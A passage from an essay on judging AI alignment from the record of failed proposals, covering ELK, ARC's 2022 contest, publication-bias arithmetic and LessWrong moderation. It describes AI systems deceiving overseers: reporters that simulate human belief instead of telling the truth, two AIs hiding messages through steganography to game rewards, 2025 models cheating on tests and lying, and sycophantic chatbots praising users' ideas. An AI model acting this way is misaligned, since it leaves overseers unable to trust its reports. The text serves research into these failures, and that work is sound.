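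The models of 2025 provided a small test of this sort. Several trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests or lied, and Leike wrote a worried internal memo. More capable models later in the year behaved better, and he now says the memo didn't age well. This is evidence against the expectation that each generation would be worse than the last, but it is much weaker evidence about a failure that begins only when models can hide their aims.

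Researchers can also study model organisms, which are models they deliberately misalign so that they know what is wrong with them. Hubinger wants some whose faults can be found only through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If a training method made such a model behave perfectly but left the hidden fault in place, the method would have broken in a laboratory in just the way pessimists predict. If methods repeatedly removed faults that behavioural tests couldn't detect, the pessimists' argument would be weaker.

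Oversight experiments could show how performance changes as the gap between overseer and model grows. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing systems smarter than the overseer had worked better than he expected. He still expects a lot to break down once models are far more capable than people.

All these tests depend on somebody anticipating the problem. The DeepMind team mostly agreed that some problems first arise in dangerous settings, but several members thought researchers could study similar ones safely beforehand. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will foresee all the dangerous problems and reproduce them in a form whose solutions carry over. Wentworth compares the difficulty to leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm took decades of large-scale use to show up, and no short laboratory test would have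 revealed it.

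## The view that the reasons for failure matter more than their number

Optimists and pessimists both argue about what is missing from the record, but a reader can avoid much of that dispute by asking why proposals failed instead of how many did. An engineer who shows that a bridge design cannot carry its own weight has refuted it, whether she picked the design at random or looked for the worst one. If the fault lies in the steel, she has also refuted every other design that relies on that steel. A counterexample to an alignment proposal is the same kind of argument, and its force does not depend on how anyone chose the proposal.

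Yudkowsky reasons this way in *AGI Ruin* when he argues against whole classes of proposal. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is easier to examine, because ARC published its reasons for rejecting each approach in enough detail for readers to check them.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's earlier camera story, the AI picks whatever actions lead to the best-looking video, even if that means tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake.

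The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its workings, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera shows afterwards. To extract this knowledge, the "latent knowledge" in the problem's name, the developers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on easy cases, in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it will answer hard questions honestly too.

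Two kinds of reporter would score perfectly on the easy cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people believe the truth. If the AI puts a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training on easy cases favours neither one unless people mislabel a case, and then it favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake.

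Christiano and colleagues then play Builder and Breaker. The Builder suggests that a person should operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results herself, since she knows about tricks that an observer would miss. The Breaker replies that the reporter could simulate an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Next the Builder proposes giving people AI assistants that extend human knowledge by doing science. The Breaker replies that gradient descent, the automatic process that trains neural networks, might find some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any research people could follow. The predictor would then know tricks that even the best-informed person doesn't, and the reporter could simulate that person.

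The two proposals failed for the same reason, though a tally would count them separately. Improving human judgement gives the reporter a better-informed human to simulate, and nothing in the training stops it from simulating one.

The rules keep the Breaker from winning too easily. She has to describe a case in which the model understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. Puzzles such as whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced don't qualify. The Builder can also object that her case is implausible or contradicts itself.

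### A proposal that broke twice

In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 contest, the public took the role of the Builder. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes the main strategies entrants submitted and a way each could fail.

One simple strategy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If two situations look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, a human simulator gives the same answers in both, while a direct translator's answers differ. But a reporter can also vary its answers a great deal without being any more honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick any possible world that fits the video.

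Many entrants tried to reward useful answers instead of merely varied ones. They added a second AI that uses the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. The better the second AI does, the more reward the reporter gets. Honest answers should help because they describe simply what the predictor has worked out. Random answers should help much less because a second AI with limited computing power would struggle to work out which activations produced them.

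This proposal breaks if the reporter uses steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. "The diamond is safe" could stand for 0 and "the diamond's still safe" for 1. During training, the two AIs could settle on such a code and use the phrasing to pass along the activations, while the literal content of the answers is only what people would have believed anyway.

The reporter can also send coded messages to the second AI through its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Suppose the true answer to such questions is yes 90% of the time. An honest yes or no then carries about 0.47 bits on average, because the second AI could usually have guessed it. An answer chosen purely as a code can carry a full bit. The dishonest reporter could therefore help the second AI more than the honest one, and earn more reward.

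Entrants found ways to block the simple codes. They stripped out differences in phrasing or allowed only a few possible answers to each question. They also required the answers to be consistent, so the reporter could not make up each uncertain answer separately. For example, if one answer is that a thief left through the window, another can't be that the window stayed shut. These restrictions could make a hidden code much harder to compute.

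The repaired proposal has a harder counterexample. The reporter can encode a message by choosing among entire possible worlds that fit the video and pass every consistency check. ARC's simplest illustration is a question about events on the dark side of the moon, which have no bearing on the other answers. Developers could leave out such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the video leaves a lot unsettled, including whether tampering took place, and the reporter can use all of it to encode the message.

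ARC did not know whether a reporter could always do this with a practical amount of computation. It considered the first break almost unavoidable and gave entries defeated by it at most an honourable mention. The harder break needed a substantial extra assumption about the world, so entries that only it defeated won prizes. Both versions count as broken in a tally, but the second fails in fewer possible worlds. The reason it fails also gives researchers something to investigate, namely how easily an AI can hide a code in a consistent story.

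### The 2022 contest as a sample

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The judges reported how many entries they received as well as which ones they liked, so the contest has a known denominator, unlike most of the public record.

Outsiders still can't examine the whole sample. ARC's write-up covers about 90% of the submissions, grouped into families, which leaves roughly 20 entries without a public verdict. ARC encouraged people to post their own entries but did not post them all itself. Readers can check whether a counterexample defeats a family as ARC describes it, but they often can't check whether the description omits something from a particular entry.

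The share of winners is not a success rate either, since a winner had beaten only the counterexamples already on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) list. The list grew during the contest. When ARC posted a counterexample to a popular idea in the comments, later entries had to handle that one too, so an idea that qualified in early January might not have qualified in February. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. ARC also says there that Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not been on its board.

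The judges saw many interesting ideas that didn't meet the condition for a prize, and warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's worth. They also admitted making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

### Convergence and effective sample size

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) judges had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Of the 29 entries in their list of winners by strategy, 16 are under helping a second AI, and another six penalise reporters that depend on too many parts of the predictor. ARC had offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break, but nobody received it. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* was an earlier sign of this similarity. It restates proposals by four people as resting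 on two hopes, one that extra sensors or experiments would reveal the tampering and the other that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering.

Some of the similarity must come from the contest, since entrants started from the same report and the same list of counterexamples. But people working separately also arrive at the same ideas, and so do AI agents that invent alignment methods.

Similar proposals tend to fail together, so each additional failure provides less information. Statisticians have the same problem with surveys that interview several members of one household. If n results all have the same variance s², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent results has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

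m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 197 entries and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, m is 197/59.8, or about 3.3. Adding more entries of the same sort would barely raise m, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 197 entries would be equivalent to about 9.6 independent ones.

This greatly weakens an argument based on the number of failures. Suppose each independent attempt would have a 20% chance of surviving if ELK were easy, and no chance if it were impossible. If all 197 attempts failed independently, the likelihood ratio in favour of impossibility would be 1/0.8¹⁹⁷, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. With 3.3 independent failures, it would be about 2.

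The formula is only a rough guide. Nobody has measured the correlation between ELK proposals, so 0.3 is just an example. The formula also assumes that every pair of entries is equally similar, but two versions of the second-AI strategy have far more in common with each other than with an unrelated idea.

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest prize in the first round, for an unrelated idea. It can be illustrated by a series of robberies in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster each time, until the camera can no longer catch it moving. A direct translator gives almost the same answers about the last visible attempt and the first invisible one. A human simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. Marks proposed penalising such jumps. This fails if the predictor's own description of the world jumps, for instance because it consists of sentences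 in which adding "not" reverses the meaning. This failure is more informative than a seventeenth failure of the second-AI strategy would be.

Proposals that look quite different can also fail for the same reason. A human simulator contains a model of a person, so some entrants wanted to penalise any reporter whose workings would help another model predict what people believe. Two others wanted to penalise reporters that someone could easily adapt to a different predictor. An earlier version of this second idea resembles a test in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), which suggests exposing a fake Chinese interpreter by playing him a recording in another language and seeing whether he still "translates" it. A human simulator could avoid both penalties by scrambling its workings so thoroughly that nobody could put them to another use.

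Several of ARC's counterexamples, including this one, assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. If that is true of advanced AI systems, the assumption also rules out proposals that nobody has submitted yet, but if it is false, many of the recorded breaks become weaker at once. Convergence therefore weakens an argument based on reasons less than one based on counts, but someone who relies on reasons has to defend a few assumptions that support much of the record.

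Christiano sees similar dependence among the methods that AI companies now use. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes efforts to shape how models generalise as promising but very correlated. They could all fail if highly capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details of the training. Methods for monitoring and containing models could likewise all fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. A company that combines ten such methods may be much less protected than it would be if the ten were independent.

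### Possible failures and observed ones

ARC's counterexamples describe what could happen in the worst case. Nobody had observed a reporter hiding messages in a consistent story about a robbery. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* warns that many of these objections will seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and notes that ARC admits this. In one, the predictor thinks about the diamond atom by atom, which would make honest translation extremely complicated. ARC itself calls this example not particularly realistic.

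Christiano and colleagues defend the worst-case standard by arguing that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also think it may be easier to find a method that works in every simple case than one that handles messy real systems, because researchers can test ideas on paper without waiting for experiments. These are good reasons for ARC to work this way, but they don't show that the possible failures are likely. A worst-case counterexample proves that a proposal isn't guaranteed to work, and anyone who concludes from it that alignment is hard must also argue that such cases will arise.

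Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues later built something close to the second-AI proposal, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one language model to describe another model's activations in English, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. They rewarded the first model for how accurately the second one rebuilt them. This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the meaning of the activations, so the two models could have developed a code.

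The descriptions stayed readable anyway. The researchers had first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and during later training they added a penalty that helped keep the text intelligible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes such a safeguard as a way to prevent descriptions that the rebuilding model can exploit but people can't understand, a failure very close to ARC's first counterexample. The rebuilt activations accounted for 30 to 40% of the variation in the originals after the initial training and 60 to 80% by the end, and the descriptions became more informative to readers over the same period.

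This is some evidence that the simple break can be avoided in practice, at least with today's models, but it is not conclusive, because a readable text can still carry a code in its phrasing. The descriptions also contain false details. For instance, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. The reward does not penalise such an error if it helps the second model. The experiment mostly does not test ARC's harder counterexample, in which an AI understands things people can't check.

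Relying on reasons doesn't remove selection effects either. A sound counterexample refutes a proposal regardless of how the proposal was found, but it doesn't refute unrelated proposals, and selection affects which families of proposals people explore. ARC told entrants in the contest rules that better training data alone probably could not solve ELK, and that it was most interested in methods that use a model's internal structure. It held other methods to a higher bar. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest I am*, the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. It probably drew more entries from people who already liked ARC's approach than from people who thought the whole approach was mistaken.

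Selection can also affect the arguments. A Breaker who thinks of twenty objections and publishes the most convincing one will sometimes publish a mistake. Christiano's first story against imitative generalization contradicted itself and could have been such a mistake. ARC doubts one of its own contest counterexamples, about compressing the predictor's state, because the most obvious version would require the AI to list every possible world. Readers can trust the reasons more than the count only if they or someone they trust has checked the reasons.

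### ELK in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has found a general solution to ELK, but researchers now understand one class of failures more precisely. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

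Their proof makes the ambiguity between ARC's two reporters precise. Suppose an evaluator judges every training case correctly but would make a mistake in some case outside training. An honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator then behave identically in training, so a strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, the result is worse, because every agent that maximises its reward will be a simulator.

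Unlike any number of failed proposals, the theorem covers strategies in this class that nobody has tried, so it doesn't depend on which ones people announced. But it proves only that a dishonest agent is possible and doesn't estimate the probability of one. It also doesn't cover training processes that happen to favour honest agents or methods that look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so their result doesn't address the mismatch in concepts behind many of ARC's counterexamples, and they don't propose a solution.

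The old reasons for failure also apply to new proposals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgements from better and worse evaluators, in the hope that developers can then ask it to answer as an ideal evaluator would. Entrants in 2022 had suggested a similar extrapolation to better evaluators. ARC answered that the model could learn to simulate each evaluator it had seen, and then behave badly when asked to answer as one that the training process could never have produced. Although the new proposal wasn't in the 2022 sample, researchers can test whether it fails in this way.

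Experiments have also begun to replace some of the hypothetical cases. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of October 2025* describes how researchers trained three families of models to keep secrets so that they could test methods for extracting them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that their developers had already censored, such as Qwen3-32B, and measures how many facts each method recovers and how often the models still lie or refuse to answer. Because the researchers in these tests know the hidden facts, they can score a method directly, which they could not do if the model had information they lacked.

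Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. They examined methods that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will give true answers to hard ones, and methods that use no human labels at all. The usual datasets often have three convenient properties. Truth is at least as prominent as any other feature of the data, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties, and no method performed reliably well on any of them. Combining methods helped only partly. The paper gives reasons for the failures it observed, which a later method can try to address.

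In 2026, Anthropic researchers still counted ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike failures that a public benchmark can measure. ARC has moved on from collecting training strategies. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. He now leads ARC's attempt to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does. ARC hopes to use such explanations to predict, for example, whether a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano gives the most ambitious version of this plan about a 10% chance of success before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

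## How far filters can change what the record shows

A simple model shows that a filter could have greatly changed the number of broken proposals on record, which matters to anyone who judges alignment by that number. All the numbers in the model are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for alignment proposals.

Suppose researchers have made 200 attempts and half of them broke. The table shows how many reach the public record under two filters, with each attempt's chance of entry in brackets.

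| Outcome | Attempts | Recorded if critics publicise breaks | Recorded if authors hide failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 100 | 60 (0.6) | 10 (0.1) |
| Partial success | 80 | 8 (0.1) | 32 (0.4) |
| Unbroken | 20 | 4 (0.2) | 16 (0.8) |
| Total | 200 | 72 | 58 |
| Share broken | 50% | 83% | 17% |

If critics publicise breaks, an outsider would conclude that most attempts fail. If authors hide failures, the same attempts would lead an outsider to conclude that most succeed at least partly.

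Filters can be this strong even if nobody behaves outrageously. If each of the six steps from an idea to the record favoured broken attempts by only 35%, broken attempts would be about six times (1.35⁶) as likely as others to enter the record. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) describes a similar build-up in one person's thinking, where confirmation bias acts at several stages and compounds. It predicts that bias will matter more in alignment theory than in most subjects because there is less direct evidence to correct it.

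Researchers in other fields have measured filters at least as strong. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) estimates that statistically significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Drug companies must register their trials with the US regulator, so researchers can count the missing ones directly. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. These filters favour successes. They show how strong a filter can be, but not whether the filters in alignment favour successes too.

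### What a recorded break is worth

The filter matters most when people use the record to judge how hard alignment is. Suppose 80% of proposals break if alignment is hard and 40% break if it is easy. For someone who sees a random sample of attempts, each break has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, in favour of "hard". Ten independent breaks give a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose a broken attempt has a 0.6 chance of entering the record and any other attempt has a 0.1 chance. If alignment is hard, 100 attempts leave on average 48 breaks and 2 survivors in the record, so 96% of the entries are breaks. If alignment is easy, they leave 24 breaks and 6 survivors, so 80% are breaks. The likelihood ratio of a recorded break is therefore only 0.96/0.8, or 1.2, and ten recorded breaks give a combined ratio of about 6 to 1 in favor of alignment being hard. Correlated failures would weaken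 the evidence further.

Filtering makes a recorded survivor stronger evidence that alignment is easy. In a random sample, survivors make up 60% of attempts if alignment is easy and 20% if it is hard, a ratio of 3 to 1. In the filtered record, they make up 20% and 4% respectively, a ratio of 5 to 1.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let h be the share of proposals that break if alignment is hard, and e the share that break if it is easy. Broken attempts enter the record with chance a and the others with chance b. If alignment is hard, the chance that a given entry is a break is

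ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

and if alignment is easy, the same expression applies with e in place of h. Dividing one by the other, and writing r for a/b, gives the likelihood ratio of a recorded break in favour of "hard":

(h/e) × (er + 1 − e) / (hr + 1 − h)

For a recorded survivor, the ratio in favour of "easy" is

((1 − e)/(1 − h)) × (hr + 1 − h) / (er + 1 − e)

The filter appears only in the second factor of each formula, and these two factors are reciprocals. Multiplying the two ratios therefore cancels the filter, so the product is always the same. In this example it is 6 (2 × 3 without a filter and 1.2 × 5 with it). A filter of this kind shifts evidential weight from breaks to survivors, or the reverse.

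| Chance of entry for broken attempts, compared with others | One recorded break favours "hard" by | Ten recorded breaks | One recorded survivor favours "easy" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Equal | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 6 times | 1.2 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 30 times | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |

A recorded break never favours "easy" in this model, however strong the filter, because its ratio approaches 1 as r grows but doesn't fall below it. A long enough record could therefore make up for the filter. With r at 6, about 38 independent breaks would supply as much evidence as ten in a random sample. But a single recorded survivor would cancel about nine breaks, so a pessimist who relies on such a record has to be very sure that it contains no survivors.

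Andrews and Kasy give a version of the formula that covers any kind of result. To get the likelihood of a published result, they multiply its ordinary likelihood by its chance of publication, then divide by the average chance of publication under the hypothesis. When a reader compares two hypotheses, the result's own chance of publication cancels, so publication affects the comparison only through the averages. Here an attempt's average chance of entering the record is 0.5 if alignment is hard and 0.3 if it is easy, so the likelihood ratio is again 2 × 0.3/0.5 = 1.2.

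The result also depends on the two break rates, h and e, which are as uncertain as the filter. Christiano's argument about how little effort the field has made implies that h and e are close, since most proposals would break whether alignment is hard or easy. If 95% of proposals break when alignment is hard and 90% when it is easy, ten breaks favor hard alignment by less than 2 to 1 even in a perfectly random sample, so filters matter little on this view.

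Readers who ignore the filter can end up favouring the wrong hypothesis. Suppose alignment is easy, broken attempts are six times as likely to enter the record as the others (r = 6), and the record has ten entries. On average, eight are breaks and two are survivors. Treating them as a random sample gives odds of 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1, in favour of "hard", while correcting for the filter gives 5²/1.2⁸, or about 6 to 1, in favour of "easy". With these break rates, further entries would make readers who ignore the filter more confident in the wrong answer whenever r is above about 2.4.

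Nissen and colleagues found the same effect in a model of how scientific claims become accepted facts. Readers in the model update correctly on each published result but don't know that negative results are less likely to be published. If too few negative results appear, each new publication raises belief in a false claim on average. In that case, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help and can make the problem worse.

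### Why the record cannot reveal its own filter

An outsider needs to know r to correct for the filter, but the record doesn't contain it. The odds that a recorded attempt is broken equal the true odds multiplied by r. In a record that is 83% broken, the odds are 5 to 1. That record could come from attempts that were 83% broken with no filter, 50% broken with r at 5, or 33% broken with r at 10, and collecting more entries wouldn't distinguish these cases. Even someone who knew the true share of broken attempts could work out only the ratio of the entry chances, not the chances themselves, because halving both makes the record shorter without changing its proportions.

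Andrews and Kasy got around this by using replications. Suppose a second team repeats each published study in the same way and publishes its results whatever they are. Without a filter, pairs in which only the original found a significant effect should be about as common as pairs in which only the repeat did. If the first kind is much more common, the imbalance measures how strongly publication favoured significant results among the originals.

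That method is hard to apply to alignment. It relies on honest studies disagreeing by chance, but checking a sound counterexample twice gives the same answer both times. The method might work for noisy experiments on training techniques if other teams repeated them and reported every result, but Navaie's pilot study suggests that such replications are still rare.

A list of all attempts would help even if the outcomes of some were unknown. In the earlier case, broken attempts enter the record with a chance of 0.6 and others with a chance of 0.1. If the outsider knows that an attempt took place, a recorded break again counts for the full 2 to 1 in favor of "hard". Each attempt missing from the record counts for "easy" by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 to 1, because survivors are more likely to be missing. Ten recorded breaks out of 20 known attempts, with the other 10 missing from the record, would give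 about 35 to 1 for "hard". Ten out of 33, with the other 23 missing, would give about 2 to 1 for "easy".

Without such a list, an outsider can still set bounds by assuming a limit on how strong the filter is. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities of sample selection* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes a method of this kind that Aronow and Lee proposed in 2013. The paper applies it to the scores of 847 Aymara students, members of an indigenous minority in northern Chile, who averaged 502 on a national mathematics test. If every Aymara student had taken the test, the average would have been between 410 and 591, assuming that no student was more than nine times as likely to take it as any other.

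By the same reasoning, if a record is 83% broken and neither kind of attempt is more than twice as likely to enter it as the other, the true share lies between 71% and 91%. The range is 45% to 97% if the limit is six times, and 14% to 99% if it is 30 times. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them in a small record.

The bounds on the strength of the evidence are even wider. If r can be anywhere between one-sixth and 6, the strength of ten recorded breaks as evidence could be anywhere between 6 to 1 and about a million to 1. Miratrix and colleagues narrowed their range for the test scores by assuming that the full set of scores was symmetrical, but they note that such assumptions are less often available for outcomes with only a few categories. "Broken" and "unbroken" are such categories, so the outsider has to argue directly about how strong the filter could be.

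### When the filter depends on how hard alignment is

So far, an attempt's chance of entering the record has been the same whether alignment is hard or easy, but it might differ. If nearly everything breaks, critics may tire of writing up failures. Suppose broken attempts enter the record with a chance of 0.2 if alignment is hard and 0.6 if it is easy, while survivors enter with a chance of 0.1 either way. One recorded break then favours "hard" by 1.1 to 1, and ten favour it by about 3 to 1.

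Filters can even reverse which hypothesis the evidence favours. If alignment is easy, companies might build working methods into their products and hardly ever describe them, so that survivors enter the record with a chance of only 0.01. If alignment is hard, a survivor might attract enough attention to enter with a chance of 0.6. With breaks entering at 0.6 in both cases, the record would be 80% broken if alignment is hard and 98% if it is easy. Ten recorded breaks would then favour "easy" by about 7 to 1.

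The record of breaks can't rule out that story, though it is far-fetched and Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that companies are secretly this competent. Once the chances of entering the record can vary freely with the difficulty of the problem, the formula no longer guarantees that a break is evidence that the problem is hard, and there is no limit on how far the filter can change what the record shows. Anyone who draws a conclusion from the tally has to assume that the filter would be roughly the same whether the problem is hard or easy, or explain how it would differ.

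A result's chance of entering the record can also change with what people believe. Ecologists once proposed that more symmetrical animals are more attractive and mate more successfully. Nissen and colleagues describe how the first publications on this idea reported only strong associations. Negative findings became more common later, probably because they were more interesting once the idea was established. In their model of a scientific community, when the chance of publishing a negative result rose with belief in the claim, the community accepted far fewer false claims in many of the cases they tried.

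In alignment, a community of pessimists would be similarly surprised by a proposal that survives. Suppose a survivor's chance of entry rises linearly from 0.1, when nobody thinks alignment is hard, to 1, when everybody is certain of it. Breaks still enter with a chance of 0.6. When belief in "hard" is 90%, survivors enter with a chance of 0.91, and a recorded break favors "hard" by 2.4 to 1, twice the ratio at the start. The absence of survivors is therefore more informative in a community that would give one a lot of attention. It is less clear whether pessimists would do so, since apparent progress can also embarrass people who have publicly predicted failure.

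### Updating on the report

The idea behind these calculations is older than the dispute about alignment. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever salesman who wants you to buy a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things but chooses which ones to say. If you simply update on each statement, he can make you believe almost anything, provided he has enough facts to choose from.

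Yudkowsky's answer is to update on both the salesman's statement and the fact that he made it. He illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a prize. She picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, she should switch to door 3. If he opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when she has picked the door with the prize, she should stay. Her best choice depends on the host's rule, even though she sees the same thing in each case.

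Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, calculated the odds for another of Yudkowsky's examples. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. If she had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If she reports only the heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

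A list of three broken proposals is stronger evidence that proposals generally fail if the critic picked the three at random than if she listed the only three she could break out of ten. When Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he can find gaping holes in every candidate plan, he is partly claiming that he hasn't left out plans he failed to break. Even if that is true, his claim covers only the plans that reached him.

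According to Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities*, a reader can safely ignore the reporting rule and update on a reported fact alone only if the report was equally likely in every possible situation in which the fact is true. The paper shows that this condition rarely holds. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) makes the related point that people get such puzzles wrong because they list the possible states of the world but leave out what the reporter might have chosen to reveal, not because ordinary probabilistic updating fails. For the alignment record, a complete list would have to include everything critics could have published and didn't, which nobody can write down.

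If the reporting rule is partly unknown, the reader can work with a range of probabilities. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* analyzes a Monty Hall game in which nobody knows which door the host prefers when he has a choice. After he opens door 2, the probability that the prize is behind the contestant's door is between 0 and one-half, so switching is never the worse choice. An argument about alignment could likewise succeed without an exact value for r if it held for every plausible value.

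Yudkowsky also warned against using filters as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows the arguments for her own side has no reason to suppose that an opponent's selective case hides more of them. The blogger dkl9 (2023) adds in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that arguing convincingly for something false is often hard, so even a one-sided argument usually provides a little evidence. This also holds in the model as long as the entry chances don't depend on the answer.

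One commenter under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* proposed that listeners should become suspicious as soon as a salesman starts to speak. Yudkowsky replied that their confidence in the salesman's claim should start at one-half and rise with each point he makes, because each point rules out the possibility that he had fewer. It should fall sharply when he stops, because he has apparently run out of points. By this reasoning, a list of broken proposals is strong evidence that alignment is hard only if it is longer than the reader would expect if alignment were easy.

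Davis was more worried about filters that many people share. Readers can adjust for one biased reporter because her reports differ from everyone else's, but comparing reporters doesn't expose the bias when they all face the same social pressures. As a partial remedy, he suggests that people tell readers how they select what they report, since "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A reader who knows the selection rule won't be misled, though she can still lose information. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) modelled a researcher who wants to persuade an evaluator to accept a treatment. In their simplest example, selective reporting left the evaluator worse off when accepting the treatment was costly enough.

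Several readers doubted that Davis's remedy would work. One pointed out that a thousand people presenting cherry-picked evidence will sway an audience more than a million who announce that they avoid the subject. Another tried to design a way to detect suppressed facts by comparing several newspapers with the same bias. He gave up because papers also differ for innocent reasons, such as where they are based, and concluded that suspecting a filter doesn't tell a reader how to undo it. The reader may correct too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

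In the first comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked which filters doctors, lawyers, teachers and others typically apply, and so how much their testimony is worth. Answering that question for alignment means finding out who announces proposals and who writes up what happened to them.

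## Which proposals are announced in public

Most people who think of a way to align AI have no colleagues in the field to show it to. They can submit it to LessWrong, a web forum where researchers and amateurs have debated alignment for years. Its moderators read every new user's first post before it appears, so a newcomer can announce a proposal there only if the moderators approve it.

### Newcomers on LessWrong

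The moderators used to approve many weak first posts and let readers vote them down. In April 2023, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced that they would be stricter, because many newcomers wanted to talk about AI but had little attachment to the site's standards of argument. They soon began rejecting more first posts outright. They also opened a public log of the rejections, described in *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), so that readers could check the moderators' judgement.

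A moderator who rejects a post ticks one or more standard reasons, and the author receives a longer explanation of each. The reasons for rejecting a post about AI include that it is too basic, ignores earlier discussion, is poorly reasoned or takes too long to reach its point. These standard reasons concern the quality of the post rather than how its proposal would fail, though moderators often add a message of their own.

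One moderator drafted general answers to two common kinds of proposal in a comment under the April announcement. Some newcomers suggest an AI that does nothing. The moderator called this a very expensive rock, since other people will still build AIs that act. Others suggest telling the AI in plain English to do something helpful. The moderator replied that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue any particular goal, and that the instruction relies on many unstated assumptions. The moderator recommended about 16 hours of reading and 4 hours of serious thought before another attempt, and was content to turn away people who wouldn't do that much.

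Chatbots then made proposals much easier to write. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) addresses people who believe that they and a chatbot have discovered a new framework for alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion". Companies train chatbots to give answers that people like, so a chatbot that infers that its user wants to be a serious researcher will act as an enthusiastic assistant and praise the idea almost regardless of its quality. Chatbots also sent people to LessWrong. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material, and all of them suggested the site.

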